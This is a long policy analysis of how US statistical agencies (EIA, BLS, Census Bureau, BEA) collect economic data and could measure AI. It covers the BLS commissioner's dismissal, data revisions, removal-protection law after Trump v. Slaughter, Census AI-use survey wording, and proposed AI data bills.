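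EIA's choice seems right for a statistical survey, especially a new one that depends on the industry's goodwill. A regulator would be better suited to the senators' aim of enforcing a pledge, and could collect a short list of facts about named sites. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has already approved a similar proposal, according to 商傳媒, for a register of large loads to which utilities would report customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

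### How long the process has taken

The table measures each step from Abbey's announcement. The last two dates are estimates.

| Date | Step | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Abbey announces surveys of data centres | – |
| 25 March 2026 | Voluntary pilots begin | Under 4 months |
| 30 September 2026 | EIA's target for finishing both rounds of pilots | 10 months |
| 27 November 2026 | First notice of the national survey | Nearly 12 months |
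| 26 January 2027 | Public comments close | Nearly 14 months |
| Late April 2027 | Possible budget-office approval | Between 16 and 17 months |
| Late 2027 or later | First national figures | About 2 years or more |

The estimate for approval is based on another EIA survey, the annual survey of energy use in manufacturing. EIA published the first notice for that survey, *Agency Information Collection Extension With Changes* (2026), on 9 February and the second (EIA, 2026) about 12 weeks later, on 5 May. At the same pace, the second notice for the data centre survey would appear around 20 February 2027, and a full 60-day review would end in late April. Companies would then need time to answer, and EIA would need time to check the results.

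Although EIA already had the legal power, a staff and decades of survey experience, it will still need about two years to produce a first national figure. The Paperwork Reduction Act accounts for only about five months of that. Most of the first year went on planning and testing the questions, which a new AI office would also have to do, probably with less experience. Skipping these steps is risky, as the cryptocurrency survey showed.

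The first figures will also be old when they appear. EIA plans to collect data for the previous year, so a survey in 2027 would describe 2026. That delay is tolerable for planning power stations, which take years to build, but it would be a serious weakness in a survey of frontier AI models, which developers replace within months.

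## The Bureau of Labor Statistics: trusted numbers and a dismissed commissioner

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. In the report, the bureau also cut its job figures for the previous two months by a total of 258,000. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the numbers but offered no evidence. Ten months later his nominee for commissioner told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the data.

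The president dismissed the BLS commissioner in an afternoon, and the law did nothing to protect her. The bureau's methods and career staff still protected the numbers, and it went on publishing figures he disliked.

### Why people relied on the figures

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys. One asks roughly 120,000 businesses and government agencies how many people are on their payrolls, and BLS uses it for the headline number of jobs gained or lost. The other asks households who is working or looking for work, and BLS uses it to calculate the unemployment rate.

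The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets its release dates in advance, so everyone would notice a delay. Its *Employment Situation Summary* (2025), the report that preceded the dismissal, scheduled the next one for 8:30 a.m. on Friday 5 September. The bureau does the same for large corrections, as in its *2025 Preliminary Benchmark Revision to Establishment Survey Data* (2025), which named the day and hour. There is no first estimate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped the work, and that reason was public.

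Career economists and statisticians compile the figures. The commissioner, the bureau's only political appointee, normally sees them a couple of days before publication, when they are already final. To falsify them, a commissioner would need the help of many people, any of whom could go to Congress or the press. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, said she expected whistleblowers to expose any real meddling.

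BLS also publishes its own errors. One web page lists its first, second and third job estimates for every month since 1979. Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, ignoring direction. When upward and downward revisions offset each other, the average is +8,000, so the first estimates have shown little bias over the long run.

BLS could avoid most of these revisions by waiting two months, but employers, investors and the central bank want an early reading. The bureau's *Revisions to jobs numbers* defends its early estimates as generally very good but acknowledges that a revision sometimes changes the picture of job growth. For November 2012, for example, the bureau first reported 146,000 new jobs and later revised this to 247,000.

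### How the figure for June 2025 changed

| Estimate of the change in jobs in June 2025 | Published | Figure | What BLS had added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 July 2025 | +147,000 | – |
| Second | 1 August 2025 | +14,000 | Late reports and new seasonal factors |
| Third | 5 September 2025 | −13,000 | More late reports and new seasonal factors |
| After the annual benchmark | In the data of 6 March 2026 | −20,000 | Tax records |

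The last figure comes from nteract's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*, which tracks successive versions of the official data. BLS revised a gain of 147,000 jobs to a small loss, a change that is less alarming than it looks because of how BLS calculates the figure.

The bureau starts from the previous month's total and applies the growth at employers that reported for both months:

this month's jobs = last month's jobs × (respondents' jobs this month ÷ the same respondents' jobs last month) + an allowance for new and closed businesses

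The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. Suppose the employers who answer on time have increased their staff by 0.09%. Leaving aside the allowance and seasonal adjustment, BLS would report a gain of 144,000 jobs. If late answers lower the growth to 0.01%, the gain shrinks to 16,000. That revision changes the estimate of total employment by less than a tenth of a percent but removes almost 90% of the reported gain.

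The other source of monthly revisions is seasonal adjustment. Employment rises and falls with the seasons, for example when ski resorts open and close, and BLS removes the usual pattern to show the underlying trend. BLS first estimated that, before adjustment, the economy gained 517,000 jobs in June 2025, and it attributed most of that gain to the time of year. It recalculates the seasonal pattern every month using the newest data, so unexpected June figures can change the estimate for May.

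It is possible to separate the two effects. In a set of slides about revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the revision to the unadjusted figure as the result of additional reports, and the remainder as the result of seasonal adjustment. The same method applied to the revisions of 1 August gives this:

| Month | Total revision | From additional reports | From seasonal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
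| May 2025 | −125,000 | −28,000 | −97,000 |
| June 2025 | −133,000 | −154,000 | +21,000 |
| Both months | −258,000 | −182,000 | −76,000 |

So late reports account for more than the whole June revision, and most of the May revision came from a new estimate of what is normal for May. Neither revision required a decision by the commissioner.

Even if every employer in the BLS sample responded, the jobs estimates would be uncertain, because the sample doesn't include all employers. Edgeworth Economics' *The 258k Employment Revision in the BLS Jobs Report* calculates that the first estimate for July 2025, a gain of 73,000 jobs, had a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 89,500 to a gain of 235,500. Applying the same margin to June's first estimate gives a range from a loss of 15,500 to a gain of 309,500. June's third estimate, a loss of 13,000, was just inside that range, so the first estimate's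 error was unusually large but still possible.

The last step is the annual benchmark, in which BLS replaces its survey estimate for March with a total based on unemployment insurance tax records. Employers must tell their state every quarter how many workers they have in jobs covered by the insurance, and these records cover about 97% of payroll jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The records arrive too late for a monthly report, but they are close to a full count.

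The correction for March 2025 was large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reported that the survey had overstated employment by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. After seasonal adjustment, the difference was 898,000. BLS spread this difference over the preceding year, which lowered each month's growth by about 75,000 jobs. It also updated the later months, and its estimate of job growth in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Situation Summary*, 2026).

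An error can grow this large because each monthly estimate builds on the one before. The error arises partly because new businesses are not yet in the sample and closed ones usually stop answering. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* explains that BLS accounts for these businesses with a model based on past openings and closings. If fewer businesses open than in the past, the model adds too many jobs every month until the tax records arrive.

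A large revision is poor evidence of tampering, though none of this proves that tampering is impossible. Someone who inflated the first estimate would have to either let the bureau correct it in public two months later, or falsify the late reports as well and then get around the tax filings of nearly every employer in the country.

### The dismissal and the year without a commissioner

The July report showed only 73,000 new jobs for the month and included the two revisions. Trump called all three figures rigged. He also accused BLS of inflating job growth before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris.

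The published estimates do not fit either accusation. The July figure barely changed in later revisions, going from 73,000 to 79,000 and then to 72,000. The third estimate was lower than the first in all ten months of 2025 that have both, so the first estimates, which get the headlines, made the economy under Trump look better than it was. In the last report before the 2024 election, BLS put October's job growth at only 12,000 and cut its August and September figures by a combined 112,000, which was bad news for the party in power.

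When Trump announced McEntarfer's successor, he gave a different reason, writing that BLS had for years been releasing "VERY inaccurate numbers" (Fox Business, *Trump picks veteran staffer to head Bureau of Labor Statistics*). This complaint is more reasonable than the accusation of rigging, and the bureau's critics have some evidence for it.

Trump did not legally need a reason to dismiss McEntarfer. Under Title 29 of the U.S. Code, the commissioner holds office for four years "unless sooner removed", and the statute sets no conditions for removal. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer, a Biden nominee, in January 2024, so well over two years of her term remained. The fixed term discourages new presidents from routinely replacing the commissioner, but only by custom, which Trump was free to ignore.

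William Wiatrowski, the career deputy, took over as acting commissioner. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until BLS fixed its problems, and economists of both parties objected to his nomination. The White House withdrew it at the end of September 2025.

The second nominee, Brett Matsumoto, was a much safer choice. He had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. At his confirmation hearing in June 2026, he expressed faith in the career staff and contradicted the president's claim that the agency's numbers were fake, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees (Mutikani (2026)). He took office as the 17th commissioner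 on 11 August (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner* (2026)). By then, BLS had been without a confirmed head for just over a year.

During that year the bureau revised June's job growth to a loss, published the benchmark revision that removed more than two-thirds of the job growth it had reported for 2025, and, in August 2026, reported a surprise drop in employment. If the dismissal was meant to produce better news, it failed. It could still have made staff reluctant to propose a change in method that would lower a figure, and nobody outside BLS would easily find out.

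### What the critics got right

Kevin Hassett, then the president's chief economic adviser, claimed that the revisions were the largest since 1968. Horrigan found this "not quite accurate" in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning, but not for the reasons*. The June revision of 133,000 was the sixth largest since 2003, when BLS began choosing employers by random sampling, and the largest if the pandemic months are excluded. Revisions varied more under the older sampling method, and the June revision ranked only 23rd since 1979.

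Whether revisions have been getting worse depends on the starting point. The average gap between first and third estimates, ignoring direction, has been 51,000 jobs since 2003, down from 61,000 between 1979 and 2003. But the yearly averages were about 50,000 in 2023 and 2024, higher than from 2016 to 2019, when they ranged from 19,000 to 34,000.

The benchmark is the critics' best evidence. The correction for March 2025 was 0.5% of employment, while corrections over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%. An error of almost 900,000 jobs can matter a great deal to a central bank deciding whether to cut interest rates, and the Federal Reserve learned of this one many months late.

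Falling response rates probably make all of this harder. About 60% of sampled employers answered the payroll survey before the pandemic, but only a little over 40% did in 2025. The household survey's response rate was 64.3% in January 2026, though severe winter storms lowered it that month (Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026)). The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* offers a public tool for tracking revisions, based on research into how reliable the data remain as fewer people answer.

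It was fair to ask whether McEntarfer was doing enough about this, since a better commissioner might do something about it. But the remedies are mostly technical and expensive. For example, BLS has changed its model of new and closed businesses to use current survey responses every month, and it could pay for more staff to chase late employers. The administration was instead making cuts, which Shierholz said had "knee-capped" the bureau that Matsumoto would inherit.

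The error was smaller in the latest benchmark. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated it at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, for March 2026. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027. This is one good year after several bad ones, and larger errors in individual industries offset one another in the total. The survey's estimate was 3% too low for the information industry and 1.4% too high for wholesale trade.

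### Trust before and after

In a Reuters poll in July 2025, before the dismissal, 89 of 100 economists and other policy specialists had at least some concern about the quality of US economic data. They worried mainly about budgets, staff and response rates.

Polling for the American Statistical Association found that the share of American adults who trusted federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The commissioner was dismissed between the two polls, but there were also months of argument about the data in that time, and a five-point drop is not huge. It is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the firing.

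Investors seem to have kept trusting the figures. On 5 September 2025, five weeks after the dismissal, BLS reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August. Treasury yields fell, as they usually do when weak job growth makes interest-rate cuts more likely. Traders who thought the White House now controlled the numbers would have had less reason to react, or might have assumed the truth was even worse.

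Shierholz thought the president's rhetoric and the loss of resources could do more lasting damage than any attempt to alter the data. This seems plausible, because employers who have heard that the jobs figures are fake have one more reason not to answer the survey, and fewer responses make the figures less reliable.

### Argentina after 2007

Argentina is the standard example of a government that did interfere. Early in 2007 the government of Néstor Kirchner removed the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and put political appointees in control. Officials had earlier pressed the staff to name the shops they surveyed, information the law kept confidential. After the change in control, the official inflation rate stayed low while shoppers saw prices rising quickly.

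The economist Alberto Cavallo tested Argentina's official price index by collecting prices every day from the websites of large supermarkets. From October 2007 to March 2011, the online prices rose by about 20% a year, while the official index rose by about 8%. At those rates, a basket of goods that cost 100 pesos at the start would cost about 189 pesos after three and a half years according to the online prices, but about 131 according to the official index.

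A supermarket index leaves out rents, bus fares and much else, so Cavallo tested the method by making the same comparison for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The online indexes followed the official ones fairly closely in those countries, and only Argentina's official figures were far out of line.

The government saved money when official inflation was low, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with that figure. In 2011 it fined private economists who published their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, protected by legal immunity, began announcing an average of those estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data. After a change of government at the end of 2015, INDEC stopped publishing the index and did not start a new one until June 2016.

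INDEC's error favoured the government consistently for years, and the institute did not correct it. BLS, by contrast, found its own error by comparing its survey with tax records, and published it. But Argentina also shows how quickly an agency can lose its value once a government replaces key people. Repairing INDEC took almost a decade.

Cavallo's test worked because anyone could look up the price of milk. The nearest equivalent for an AI office would be independent estimates of training compute or chip sales by groups such as Epoch AI. A government that sets up an official series should not interfere with those groups, and should perhaps help fund them, because they may be the only ones able to show that the official numbers haven't been manipulated.

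### H.R. 4907

Four days after the dismissal, Representative George Whitesides and four other Democrats introduced the Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act, H.R. 4907. It would give removal protection to the heads of BLS, the Census Bureau, the National Center for Education Statistics and the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The Census Project's *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act* reviews the bill's text, which became public only in January 2026.

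Under the bill, each head would serve a six-year term and stay on until the Senate confirmed a successor. The president could dismiss them only for proven inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and never for the content or timing of a statistic. This last rule would have covered McEntarfer's case almost exactly. Each head would also have final authority over methods, content and release dates, but could move a date only for technical reasons and with a public explanation.

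The bill leaves out EIA, whose administrator also has no removal protection, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the figures on economic growth. It covers only four agencies, but its transition rules set the first terms for ten appointments, which suggests that someone shortened the list of agencies without updating those rules. The bill would not cover a new AI office unless Congress added it by name.

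The bill was still pending in three House committees when the Census Project analysed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the head of a new agency

Even if Congress revived the bill, the removal clause might not survive in court. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities.

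The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one person, the president. In its view, he must rely on subordinates to use that power and cannot be responsible for subordinates he is unable to dismiss. Congress therefore, it concluded, may not protect officials from dismissal if they exercise executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them, all of which the Court considers executive. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

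A statistical agency does none of those three things, and the opinion leaves a little room to treat it differently. The Court observed that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. It contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Counting jobs, or AI chips, is plainly informative. If the Court applied that passage literally, Congress could perhaps protect the head of an office that only collected and published data from dismissal.

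A cautious lawyer might advise against building an agency on that opening, with good reason. The *Buckley* passage describes work done to help Congress legislate, while BLS and EIA are parts of executive departments. The Court had also struck down removal protection for agencies with a single director in *Seila Law* (2020) and *Collins* (2021), as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* recounts. In *Collins* it declined to make an exception for an agency with narrower powers. BLS has a single head, as would most versions of an AI office.

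The power to demand data makes the problem worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court considers an agency executive when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An office that only published what companies volunteered could argue that it doesn't do this, but that argument would be much harder to make for an office that could order a frontier developer to report its training compute and have a court punish a refusal. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI office the power to compel answers and giving its head some chance of job security.

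The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day. In *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for the central bank's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. A new AI agency would have no such history. BLS was founded in 1884, but its commissioner has never had legal protection from dismissal.

Other safeguards look more secure because they set rules for the agency's procedures rather than for the president's choice of people. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

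| Safeguard | Where it exists or who proposes it | Chance of surviving a court challenge after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | H.R. 4907 | Poor for a single head, especially one who can compel answers |
| Publication without anyone else's approval | EIA's statute | Untested, since the Court did not discuss such rules |
| Senate confirmation of the head | BLS, EIA | Good, since the Constitution provides for it |
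| Release dates and methods fixed in advance | Trust Regulation, H.R. 4907 | Good, if the rules are general |

The second row matters most to EIA's admirers. If everyone in the executive branch must answer to the president, a future administration might argue that an official cannot have final authority over a government report either. This argument seems weaker than the one about dismissal, because a president who dislikes a report can still fire its author. The Court also tends to strike out an invalid removal clause and leave the rest of a statute in force, so a content rule would probably survive.

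Congress could also make interference easier to see. In *Administration, Distrust, and the Energy Transition*, Jacobs suggests requiring agencies that do climate and energy research to publish staff reports and the material behind them, so that readers can tell when a political appointee has changed the result. She also wants integrity rules written into statute. Without a statute, new leadership can undo an agency's policy. The Environmental Protection Agency updated its scientific integrity policy in January 2025, and its new administrator revoked the update that August. Jacobs also proposes partnerships with professional bodies that the public trusts, which might suit an AI office because it would need outside experts anyway.

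Career staff may be more exposed than these proposals assume. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the language in *Slaughter* was "exceptionally broad" and mentioned no exception for the civil service, although other precedents still protect it. At BLS, the commissioner's dismissal did little harm to the data because the people who compile it stayed. If a president could replace those people as easily, the American system would be much closer to Argentina's in 2007.

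### The UK's labour force survey

Britain's statistical office has much of the legal independence that American reformers want, and no British prime minister has dismissed a chief statistician over a bad jobs report. A 2007 law put the Office for National Statistics under the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament rather than to a minister.

Even so, in October 2023 the office stopped publishing estimates from its labour force survey because too few households were responding. The survey asks households about work, much as the American one does, and produces the official unemployment rate. About 40% of sampled households took part just before the pandemic, but under 20% did in 2023. The office published experimental figures based on other data instead, and brought the survey back in February 2024 with a warning about its quality. For months the Bank of England had to set interest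 rates without a reliable unemployment figure.

The causes were mundane. Interviewers had switched from in-person to telephone interviews during the pandemic, people had become less willing to answer, and the office was slow to react while it worked on a replacement survey that was repeatedly delayed. A government-commissioned review in 2025 blamed much of the trouble on the office's leadership. Independence from ministers did not help, and it may have made the problem slightly easier to overlook, because no minister was responsible for fixing it.

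British analysts could at least use payroll tax records, which count employees well but don't show who is looking for work. BLS can check the American payroll survey against similar records, which is how it found and corrected an error of 862,000 jobs. Nobody holds equivalent records for AI training, so an AI office with a poor response rate might not know how wrong its figures were.

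## How existing agencies already measure AI

A new AI office would have to build a list of businesses, test its questions and get permission to ask them. The Census Bureau, BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, have done this work for decades. The main alternative to a new office is to add AI to the surveys and accounts these agencies already produce. The Census Bureau has published figures on business use of AI since 2023, and BEA has promised a figure for the size of the AI economy by the end of 2026.

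### The Census Bureau's AI question

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers each year. It splits the sample into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. The form has 24 questions and answering is voluntary, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Only about 10–15% of businesses reply, Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. That still gives the bureau 20,000 to 30,000 replies a round, and it publishes the results within weeks.

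The bureau corrects for missing replies by giving extra weight to replies from the kinds of business that reply least. If one in ten of the sampled small firms in a state replies, each reply counts as ten. This corrects for differences in response rates between states, industries and sizes of business, but the results could still be skewed if firms that use AI are more likely than otherwise similar firms to fill in an online form. The bureau has no direct measure of such errors.

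The AI question covers the previous two weeks. The bureau has changed the rest of the wording twice:

| Period | What the question asked about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | Use of AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | Use of AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
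| Since 19 October 2026 | Use of "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early figures, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) lists those since November 2025. The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

The first change let a company answer yes if it used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts. The figure jumped by about seven percentage points. Most of that must be due to the wording, because the figure took almost another year to rise by the same amount under the new question. The exact effect is impossible to know because a government shutdown had stopped the survey for the six weeks before the change, leaving no figures under the old wording for that period. An AI office that had to reword a question could measure the difference directly by asking half its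 sample the old version for a few rounds.

The second change followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the bureau had rewritten its question to match, adding that SI was "formerly referred to as" AI. The bureau also replaced technical examples such as machine learning with everyday ones such as customer service and pricing.

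A shop owner who had never heard of super intelligence might well have answered no, but the figure fell by only 0.4 points and then recovered. It had fallen by 1.4 points early in 2026 with no change of wording, so any effect of the new wording is too small to see yet. The new examples may also have offset the strange new name. The way the change came about should worry admirers of the existing agencies, because an order about vocabulary altered a survey question within three weeks even though the Trust Regulation leaves methods to the agencies.

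The bureau sometimes adds a longer set of AI questions for 12 weeks and pools the answers from all six panels. According to the Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*, the White House budget office approved the latest supplement in advance, on 29 May 2025, on condition that the bureau submit the final questions after testing them. The bureau began asking them that November and published the results in April 2026, less than 11 months after the approval. EIA's survey of data centres will probably take about two years from announcement to first figures, although the Census Bureau had the advantage of a similar supplement it had run two years earlier.

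When businesses were asked how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were similar two years earlier. Among firms that use AI, 44% said it was helping workers do their tasks, and about 10% were using it to replace tasks.

These are managers' opinions, and Goldschlag expects them to become less useful. A company that has used AI for years while also reorganising and buying other equipment will struggle to tell which change caused it to hire or lay off workers.

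Managers have become better at predicting their businesses' AI use, according to a BEA working paper reported by TechInformed. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Two years later, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

At the end of 2025 the Census figure for AI use was about 18%. A survey of workers found that about 41% used generative AI in their jobs, and an Atlanta Fed survey of businesses put AI use at about 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) takes these figures from a Federal Reserve note and argues that all three can be right because they count different things.

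Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 workers each and one bank with 910. Only the bank uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, 91% of its workers have an employer that uses it, and about 30% use it themselves. The Census Bureau's method gives the 10% figure, and the Atlanta Fed's gives something like the 91% figure.

In the six surveys to early October 2026, an average of 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50.

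FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census figure. The estimate comes from the payment records of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. These records show actual purchases, so they don't depend on a manager's memory or understanding of a survey question, but Ramp's customers are not typical of American businesses. Ramp could also stop publishing the figures at any time.

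Of these figures, the Census Bureau's is the best measure of the share of all businesses that use AI, but it doesn't measure how much each one uses. A bakery that asked a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an insurer that processes every claim with AI. A question about spending would help, and the bureau plans to include one in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. The results will be slow to arrive, since by mid-2026 the bureau had published that survey's figures only for 2023.

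### The size of the AI economy

BEA wants to measure the production of AI instead of its use. It plans to do this with a satellite account, a separate set of figures that picks out one part of the economy and measures it by the same rules as GDP. BEA has used the method before, and found that the digital economy made up 10.0% of GDP in 2022. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, describe three steps:

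1. Choose the products that count as AI production.
2. Estimate how much of each product category is AI, where the category also includes other things.
3. Use BEA's tables of what each industry makes and buys to calculate AI's contribution to GDP, employment and pay.

The second step is the hardest because BEA's tables, though detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of blade for powered circular saws, have no category solely for AI. They group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software.

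BEA would have to estimate the AI shares from other sources, such as chipmakers' financial reports or a commercial database that it might not be able to afford. It could also use the number of data scientists and similar workers in an industry as a rough guide. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research spending in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but it has not asked consistently since. Highfill and colleagues warn that changing government surveys to measure AI separately would take many years.

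The first step also leaves room for argument. Highfill and colleagues at BEA concentrated on chips, software, computer services and research, but said that including data centre construction could be argued for. Two months later BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), listed that construction as part of AI production, along with algorithm development and energy use. Including construction will probably make the total much larger, since *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that investment in data centres had risen sharply.

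Arora promised experimental statistics during 2026. BEA still described them as a plan in late November, so there are no official results yet. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* describes similar work under way in Britain.

In *AI在GDP统计中的位置在哪里?* (2026), a brief from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, the economists Korinek and McKelvey make an outside estimate of the American AI sector's contribution in 2025. They put it at roughly $250 billion, which is less than 1% of GDP and about the size of the scheduled passenger airline industry.

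Their growth rates show how much BEA's choice of method could matter. They estimate that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Almost all of that gap depends on how one values a better model or a faster chip. BEA will have to decide how to value these improvements if it wants to publish inflation-adjusted growth, and it has no official price index for AI.

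### How the national accounts miss AI investment

In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson argue that even a good satellite account would follow the rules of GDP, which leave out much of what companies spend on putting AI to work. National accounts already treat some software and research as investment. But companies also curate data, build internal tests for their models and redesign jobs around them. Most of this spending counts as an ordinary running cost, like electricity, even though its benefits last for years.

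For example, suppose an insurer sells $100 million of insurance in a year and buys $40 million of goods and services from other firms. Of that, $10 million pays a contractor to organise its old claims records and reorganise the claims department so that an AI model can handle routine cases. An industry's contribution to GDP is its sales minus what it buys in, excluding investment:

| | As a running cost | As investment |
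|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $100 million |
| Bought-in goods and services | $40 million | $30 million |
| Insurer's contribution to GDP | $60 million | $70 million |
| New asset on the books | None | $10 million |

The same spending adds $10 million to GDP in the second column and nothing in the first. The error reverses when the insurer starts handling more claims with the same staff. Its productivity then seems to rise for no reason, because the accounts don't record the asset that made the increase possible. The accounts can therefore understate the productivity of sectors that adopt AI early, then overstate it later.

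Even when the accounts record an AI investment, they can get its size wrong. If the insurer spent another $10 million the following year on a model twice as useful, statisticians might record no growth in investment.

In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson challenged a similar argument, that unmeasured digital benefits explained America's slow productivity growth. He concluded that those benefits would have had to be implausibly large. Makridis and Brynjolfsson reply that his calculation concentrated on three computer-related sectors, while much of the work with generative AI happens elsewhere. They also accept that the accounts miss some of AI's costs, such as security breaches and losses to writers and artists. The mechanism in the insurance example is sound, but its importance to the whole economy is hard to judge without data on this kind of spending.

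Economists who study the existing accounts have found modest effects from AI at most. A paper summarised by BEA uses 2022 as its starting point and links AI to higher productivity in its main model. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that older causes explain most of the recent improvement.

### Getting usage data from AI companies

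AI companies already know how much each customer uses their models, because they bill for it. Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose that these companies report total usage by industry and region for an official index. The unit would be a standardised version of the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. The businesses using the models would have no forms to fill in. But tokens are an awkward unit, since a newer model may use far more or far fewer of them to do the same job.

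Goldschlag doubts that AI companies could sort their customers by industry, because official industry codes apply to individual workplaces and a customer may be a large firm with shops, warehouses and offices. He suggests instead that AI companies sign data-sharing agreements with a statistical agency and give it a list of their business customers and what they bought. The agency would match the list to its own confidential records of employers, much as it already does with the owners of patents. It could then publish figures on how employment and productivity differ at firms that buy AI, without naming any of them.

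This seems the most promising of the cheap options. It would combine detailed company records with a nationally representative list of employers, and would show how heavily firms use AI as well as whether they use it. Statistical confidentiality would also keep the data from regulators.

But the agreements would be voluntary, so one large developer could make the totals unreliable by leaving. The totals would also miss AI that customers get free or inside other software. Goldschlag also recommends a standard method for the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about how people use their models. This would let readers compare the companies, which is difficult while each chooses its own categories.

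### The bills on AI and jobs

Three Senate bills and one House bill, the AWARE Act (H.R. 9381), would expand data collection on AI and work. The Senate bills differ mainly in who would have to report.

| Bill | Who would report | Is it compulsory for them? | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Businesses and households that answer federal surveys | The bill does not make it so, and the Census survey is voluntary | Introduced |
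| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Companies and public bodies that choose to take part | No | Introduced |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | Listed companies and federal agencies, and later some private companies | Yes, every quarter | Introduced |

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (AI DATA Act) would mostly set requirements for existing agencies. The Census Bureau would have to ask about AI in its business survey for ten years and publish the results every quarter. It already publishes them every two weeks, so the benefit would be preventing it from quietly dropping the questions. The Labor Department would have to run a monthly survey of hiring and departures, broken down by industry, occupation and area.

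Goldschlag thinks occupations should be added to the Census Bureau's quarterly workforce data rather than collected in a survey like this. Those data come from millions of unemployment insurance records, so they allow much finer detail without a longer questionnaire. Washington state already requires employers to report occupations in these records, but getting the other states to do so in the same way would be difficult.

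Under the Workforce Transparency Act, companies could voluntarily send anonymized, aggregated data to a public database run by the Labor Department. According to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*, agencies could not hold a refusal against a company, though the department could go to court over deliberately false data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, which suggests they would cooperate. But a voluntary database would have the same weakness as Ramp's customer records, because companies that had just replaced half their staff with AI would have little reason to join.

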